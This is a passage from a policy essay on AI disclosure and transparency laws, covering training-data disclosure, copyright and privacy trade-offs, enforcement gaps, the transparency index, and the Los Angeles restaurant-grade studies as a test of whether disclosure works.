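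The risk that attackers will exploit a list of training data is a reason to publish it carefully more than a reason to keep it secret. An attacker who reads the list after training can't change what the model has already learned, but might influence the data the developer collects next. To guard against this, the developer can record a digital fingerprint of each file and reject any that have changed. For dangerous scientific material, the developer could publish the categories it removed and let a government institute check the details. Researchers would then have to trust the institute, because they could not repeat the check themselves.

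### Small and open developers

Start-ups want lighter duties than large developers, but many of the people who ask for disclosure don't care how large the developer is. A photographer loses as much when a five-person company copies her pictures as when Google does. AB 2013 makes no exception for small companies, which suits her but requires a start-up to cover the same twelve topics as OpenAI.

A safety law can exempt small developers without losing much, because the most dangerous abilities have mostly appeared in models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. The same exemption would weaken a copyright or privacy law much more. A threshold based on revenue can also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model before it sells anything.

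Open developers also ask for lighter disclosure rules because they say they already publish more than others. The EU partly agreed and excuses most of them from preparing documents for regulators and deployers. But companies often release a model's weights without its training data. A hospital that downloads such a model may know less about it than if it had bought access to a closed one. The exemption would be easier to justify if developers had to publish their training data, or a full description of it, to qualify.

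Small developers were among the first to publish the EU's summaries, so they can do the work. A reduced version of the same duty is therefore a sensible compromise. Under the EU's template, a large developer that scrapes 200,000 domains must list 20,000 of them, while a small one must list only 1,000. The shorter list does not reduce the work in proportion, because a program can produce either one. Its main benefit to the small developer is that it reveals less to competitors, but the owners of the 19,000 omitted sites cannot learn from it that their sites were scraped.

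### Consent, payment or a halt

Creators worry that governments will offer disclosure instead of the consent and payment they really want. Developers that oppose compulsory licences may accept a disclosure law to avoid them, and legislators who have just passed such a law may feel they have done enough for creators.

Creators also disagree among themselves. A publisher that has sold a developer a licence may want to keep the price secret so it can negotiate freely with the next customer. The authors whose books it licensed want to know the price so they can claim their share. If payments became public, authors could compare offers, but developers could also see how little their rivals had paid. Publishers could instead tell their own authors the price privately, which would require no disclosure by developers.

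Some safety campaigners want development to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In 2026 at least 60 organisations and experts asked for a moratorium. Even a detailed and honest report on the next models would do little to address the concerns of people who think those models could cause a catastrophe.

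The California report of 2025 took nearly the opposite view, that governments should collect evidence before deciding what to forbid. Governments can't fully follow both approaches, because nobody can test a more capable model until a developer has built it. Supporters of disclosure answer that they don't intend it to be the only measure. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling".

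A moratorium would depend on some disclosure, because officials could not enforce a limit on training without knowing who was training large models, where, and with how much compute. They could keep that information confidential, so a campaigner for a moratorium might reasonably care more about inspection than publication.

The climate ruling also suggests that companies could regret defeating disclosure laws. One reason the court gave for blocking the climate-risk reports was that California could have regulated emissions directly, Morrison Foerster notes. If a state can't make developers describe their risks, it might limit what they build instead.

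### Possible settlements

Tiered disclosure, which gives the public a summary and officials the details, would settle some of these conflicts. It works best for safety tests and trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls the limits on publication in SB 53 a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of claims over lost property, though they may make the law less useful to the public.

Tiered disclosure doesn't suit training compute well, because officials bound to secrecy can't pass each company's figures to outside researchers. Delayed disclosure might work better. If developers published the exact figure six months after releasing a model, rivals would learn less of immediate use, and researchers studying trends over several years would lose little.

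Tiers fail creators almost entirely unless the regulator will search the confidential files for their works, which the EU's AI Office won't do.

Confidential inspection can give copyright owners more information than public disclosure. In a lawsuit by authors against OpenAI, the court approved rules in September 2024 that let the authors' lawyers examine training data on a secure computer with no internet connection. xAI cites the order as proof that such data is secret, but it is at least as good evidence that a developer can show its data to an opponent without publishing it.

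But inspection is slow and expensive. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data when the company's engineers accidentally erased some of the lawyers' work in November 2024. A self-employed illustrator could not afford such a search, and under the present system she would have to sue before she could see the data. An organisation that collects royalties for thousands of artists could inspect the data for all of them if the law gave it the right.

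A searchable index would take each user much less effort. The *Bartz* settlement produced something close to one, an online list of the covered books that writers could search to find out within minutes whether they could claim. BigCode's search tool let programmers check whether their code was in its dataset. An index does not have to show anyone the whole dataset, so it protects secrets and privacy better than a published list.

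A rival could still use a searchable index of training data to look up 1,000 pages from each of 50 websites and learn which of the sites the developer had used. A stalker could check whether it contains someone else's posts. The TRAIN Act's rule that owners may ask only about their own works would prevent most of this, if whoever runs the index checks that people own what they ask about. Ownership is fairly easy to check for a website or a registered book, but harder for an anonymous forum post or a picture that thousands of people have copied.

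An index that lets people look up only their own works comes closest of the three options to meeting the demands of both creators and privacy groups. Developers would still have their main reason to refuse, since many people would use the index to find out whether they had a claim. Few developers are likely to build one unless a law requires it or a payment scheme settles the claims in advance.

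## Whether disclosure brings the results its advocates want

Most people who ask developers for information want it to lead to something else, such as payment for authors, safer models or less water taken from a river. They rely on four steps. The developer publishes a fact. Someone who cares about the fact finds and understands it. That person can act on it, for example by suing, changing supplier or imposing a fine. The developer then changes what it does.

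Authors sued Meta and Anthropic after learning from published information that the companies had trained on pirated books. Meta won on the claim about the training itself. Anthropic agreed to a settlement that covered only past conduct.

Any of the steps can fail:

- **Publication.** Most developers do not say how much data they trained on.
- **Finding and understanding.** OpenAI put its EU summary on a general help page, where few rightsholders would look. Readers of Writer's 2024 report had to do some arithmetic to notice that its chip-hours did not add up.
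- **Power to act.** Some US data workers know exactly how disturbing their work will be, but would lose their jobs if they refused it.
- **Changed conduct.** More than a third of the votes at Microsoft's 2024 annual meeting backed a report on AI data, and the company did not have to write one.

If each step succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about one time in four.

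Disclosure can also work even if no outsider reads it, because a developer may notice a problem while writing the document. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets partly for this purpose. Wan and colleagues report that some companies set up internal procedures to prepare their answers for the 2024 transparency index, which may help employees who already wanted more openness. Outsiders can rarely observe these effects.

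### Three gaps in data transparency policy

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why laws on training data may not achieve their aims. The ten researchers, all at Stanford, include Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who have led the transparency index, so the criticism comes from people who favour disclosure.

The researchers began by separating documentation from access. Documentation describes the data, or explains how the developer obtained it and whom it paid. Access lets an outsider search the data for a particular item, examine a sample or see the whole dataset. They then listed the aims of data transparency, matched each with the least disclosure that would serve it, and asked how anyone could check what the developer disclosed. The table gives five examples.

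| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement of whether the data includes any | Users cannot test this thoroughly |
| Find out whether a model trained on one's own details | A search of the data | Users can see whether the model reveals them, but cannot rule out their use |
| Find out whether a model trained on one's copyrighted work | A search of the data | Only someone with the data can confirm the answer |
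| Check whether test questions were in the data | A search of the data | The model's behaviour on the test may give clues |
| Choose products whose data workers had fair pay | Details of the workers and their pay | Customers cannot; regulators may have to rely on complaints |

Ten of the 14 aims in the full list need only documentation. The other four need access, and they include finding out what creators and privacy campaigners most want to know.

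The paper uses the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's aims and the facts it requires developers to disclose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether a dataset includes copyrighted material, but a novelist can't learn from a truthful "yes" whether it includes her book. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to let people search a dataset for a particular item.

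Even if a developer disclosed its entire dataset, an auditor could judge whether the data represented the population, but not whether the finished model was fair. A developer can compensate for an unbalanced dataset by giving some examples more weight during training, or can produce a biased model from a balanced dataset.

Supporters of AB 2013 added to its aims while legislators reduced the detail it required, which helps to explain the mismatch between the two. A legislative committee first justified the bill by saying that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing about the training data. Supporters later hoped it would also reduce bias, ease copyright and privacy problems, and inform workers about systems that might judge their performance. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators changed "a description" of the datasets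 to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact figures.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what officials can make companies do. Campaigners often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues use those labels as a cautionary example of this gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked a random sample of foods and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal agencies later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

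Training data is harder to check than the vitamins in a carton of juice, which a laboratory can test. A model may never repeat a book it trained on, even under skilled questioning. AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it and requires no audit. Under the general state law that officials would probably use, the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a missing summary as a single violation, the developer would pay less for hiding its data than the roughly $3,000 that Anthropic paid for each pirated book. A court might count many violations instead, but a developer with something to hide could still reasonably prefer that risk to disclosure. An author suing under the same general law would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that she lost money because it copied her book.

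The EU can impose much larger fines, and the biggest developers published summaries as the enforcement date approached. Fines can get developers to disclose information, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

Even complete and correct disclosure is not enough to bring the results its advocates want. US home buyers may face 50 different disclosure forms and still not understand the risks of a loan. Customers also need an alternative. If every model that writes news well was trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects can only stop using such models.

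Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule by changing what they declare instead of what they do. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers risked less by declaring it unnecessarily than by omitting it from the label. Similarly, Google's statement under AB 2013 covers its AI services from Search to YouTube and says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Such a statement is almost impossible to prove false and gives Google no reason to change its data.

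### The proposed remedies

Shen and colleagues want legislators to choose a clear aim for each disclosure rule and to consider whether disclosure is the right tool. They propose that developers submit their answers in a common format to a single website, and that one adequately funded agency enforce the rule with penalties in proportion to the violation. The EU has a common format but no single website.

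They would also write disclosures for journalists, academics, charities and lawyers, who can explain them to everyone else. This seems realistic because the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has graded the EU's summaries, work that few illustrators would have time to do themselves.

The technical remedies would let outsiders check a developer's answers without seeing all its data. Owners of material that a developer might collect could plant a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, in it. If the model later recognises the canary, the owner has evidence that the developer trained on that material. A developer could also use cryptography to commit to a dataset before training and later prove that it trained on nothing else. These methods still need work. A developer might filter out canaries, for example, and cryptographic checks treat two copies of a page as different if a single comma has changed.

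Researchers also need to decide what it means for a text to be in the data. A search for exact wording would miss a translation or a close paraphrase. A model can also sometimes join fragments to produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. A search tool for creators would therefore need to find near matches, since failing to find an exact match would not prove that a work was absent.

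The paper's case is strongest on the specification gap, because anyone can compare a law's aims with the disclosures it requires. The paper does not measure how authors or consumers fared under different laws, so it does not show how much its remedies would achieve.

### The reasons behind a dataset

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a complete list of training data would leave out the developer's reasons for choosing it. Those reasons determine whose data gets in and whose interests the developer protects.

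Suppose a list of training data shows that a model was trained on very few pages in Welsh. The developer's crawler may never have found the others, a filter may have wrongly removed them as spam, or managers may have decided that Welsh was not worth the expense. Someone who wants a better Welsh model needs to know which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

Outsiders know little about how developers build their datasets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers but do not disclose how the crawlers find new pages or which ones they collect first. Research cited by Orr suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that people build datasets by trial and error and then document them as if they had followed a plan, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

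The argument for disclosing why developers chose their training data is persuasive about bias but matters less for copyright, since a novelist can sue without knowing why a developer wanted her book. Reasons are also harder to verify than lists of data. A company can invent a respectable reason afterwards, so records made at the time, such as old versions of the filtering code, would be better evidence than a later public explanation. The campaigners' 2024 template for EU summaries included questions about some of these choices, but the European Commission dropped most of those questions.

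### Half measures and first steps

Hartzog (2023), a law professor, testified to the US Senate in September 2023 that transparency was a "half-measure", as were reducing bias, promoting ethical principles and giving people choices. He thought all of these were vital but not enough, even together, and that they could do harm by giving the impression that lawmakers had already done their job.

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that transparency does not produce accountability on its own and that lawmakers must decide what companies may and may not do. For example, a company could publish the average number of hours its content moderators spend looking at violent material, and they would still have to look at it. The strict time limit their unions want would protect them whether or not anyone read the figures.

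Supporters of disclosure reply that stronger rules depend on it. Officials can't enforce a limit on working hours without records of the hours worked, and legislators can't sensibly restrict a dangerous ability if they don't know which models have it. Despite their criticism, Shen and colleagues call disclosure a necessary first step towards protecting personal information. The California report of 2025 also recommended disclosures, partly as evidence for later laws.

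Hartzog could accept most of this, since he calls transparency vital. The main disagreement is about whether legislators will go beyond requiring disclosure. Events since 2023 give the optimists some support. Illinois has required audits, and Anthropic has moved from asking for disclosure rules to proposing a power to block models. But California and New York both considered audit requirements and dropped them, and nobody has shown that Illinois acted because of what companies had disclosed elsewhere.

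The reply also depends on the disclosures containing useful evidence. A legislator who reads that a company trained on "publicly available data" learns almost nothing about what rule to write next. Hartzog's objection therefore applies most strongly to vague disclosure laws.

### Whether the index made companies disclose more

The transparency index is a useful test of public pressure because its organisers have asked companies similar questions several times. For the 2024 edition, the 14 developers disclosed 233 pieces of new information. Some told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about their transparency. AI21 Labs published its first model card for its flagship, Jurassic-2.

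Companies also made progress in 2025. Eight of 13 disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of these disclosures. An earlier study by Wang, Huang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House to protect their weights had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

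But companies also stopped disclosing some facts. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and software detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. It disclosed far less about this in its card for o3, the model scored in 2025. Meta had listed the kinds of request that Llama 2 should treat as risky, but published no such list for Llama 4. The older documents stayed public, but companies seem more willing to disclose information once than to keep disclosing it for new models.

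The index almost certainly directly prompted companies to disclose the new facts in the 2024 reports, since they wrote those reports to answer its questions. It is less clear whether they would have published the same facts later anyway, or whether the index changed their habits, because customers, lawsuits, competitors and the approaching EU rules were also influencing them at the time.

A comparison with companies that nobody scored would help. Bommasani and colleagues describe such a comparison in face recognition. Researchers found that software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three again and found much smaller gaps. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those the first study had found. All five companies sold in the same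 market, so the criticism probably led the first three to improve.

The index's organisers made a similar comparison in 2024, and the eight developers they had scored before averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. This is weak evidence that being scored before had no effect, because the newcomers had filled in the same form and had the same chance to disclose new facts. The newcomers also included a larger share of developers that published their models' weights (three of six, compared with three of eight), and such developers tended to score higher.

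A better experiment would score about 20 developers from public information, invite a random half to take part, and later score all of them again the same way. With so few companies, though, chance could easily hide a moderate effect. The organisers could instead randomise the indicators, by writing 200 comparable ones, publishing 100 chosen at random, and secretly tracking the rest. A new law or a change in the market should affect both halves about equally, so a larger rise in scores on the published indicators would suggest that the index had an effect. The estimate would be too low if companies that disclosed more on the published indicators also became more open about the others.

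Kogen studied a 2018 ranking of 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression, using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Interviews can reveal causes that scores cannot, such as an employee using a bad score to win an argument with a manager, but people who work on such rankings may overrate them.

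None of these methods would establish whether disclosure improved anything other than transparency. To establish that, researchers would have to track an outcome, such as data workers' pay before and after a developer began publishing it.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure in other fields. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing a restaurant's letter grade from a hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and the number of people who went to hospital with food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent to 83 percent by 2003. After the cards appeared, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with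 an A and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

This became the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly thirty places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified. Ho also co-wrote the paper on the three gaps.

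Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, using other digestive illnesses as a second control. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009, more than five times as much data. They found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck Southern California in the years before the grades arrived, and that illness then fell sharply across the region. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules, they got almost the same apparent effect. When they used Southern California as the comparison and corrected the statistical model, the effect of the grades disappeared.

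In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a marked fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is the more likely explanation, because hospital cases in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, four years before the cards were introduced.

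Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on inspection scores and customers. The grades may therefore have changed where people ate and how restaurants prepared for inspections without measurably reducing illness. An AI disclosure law could likewise lead to better documents but do little to reduce the harm that prompted it.

Ho and colleagues summarise studies of other report cards, which also give mixed results. Ratings led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. Grades given to schools changed nearby house prices for a short time, then had less effect because the grades varied partly by chance. Report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals changed which patients they treated. A developer judged on its test results could similarly choose easier tests.

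### What AI disclosures lack

Restaurant grades had several advantages that probably helped them to influence customers. Few disclosures about foundation models share them.

| | Restaurant grades | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the information | A county inspector who visits | Usually the developer |
| Form | One letter | A vague summary or a report that may run to hundreds of pages |
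| Where people see it | In the window, before they eat | On a website, if they look for it |
| Alternatives | Other restaurants nearby | A few leading models, often with similar data |
| Effect on revenue | A gain for an A and a small loss for a C | Unknown |

A single letter grade for each model would be easy to read, but it would have to combine copyright, water use and the danger of biological weapons, so a customer who cared about one of these could not tell how the model did on it. Separate grades, like those in the AI Safety Index, avoid this problem. But unlike restaurant hygiene inspectors, who can examine a kitchen themselves, that index's reviewers work from public documents and companies' own answers.

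Businesses that buy access to models are most like the restaurant customers. They can run their own tests, compare suppliers and refuse to sign, and some developers took part in the 2024 index because these businesses were asking questions. But they will press for facts that affect their own risks, and a bank, for example, has little reason to ask whether a developer paid novelists for using their work.

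Novelists, data workers and people who live near data centres can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot. They need someone with legal power to receive the information developers disclose and act on it. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, got ten developers to change their practices or promise to change them.
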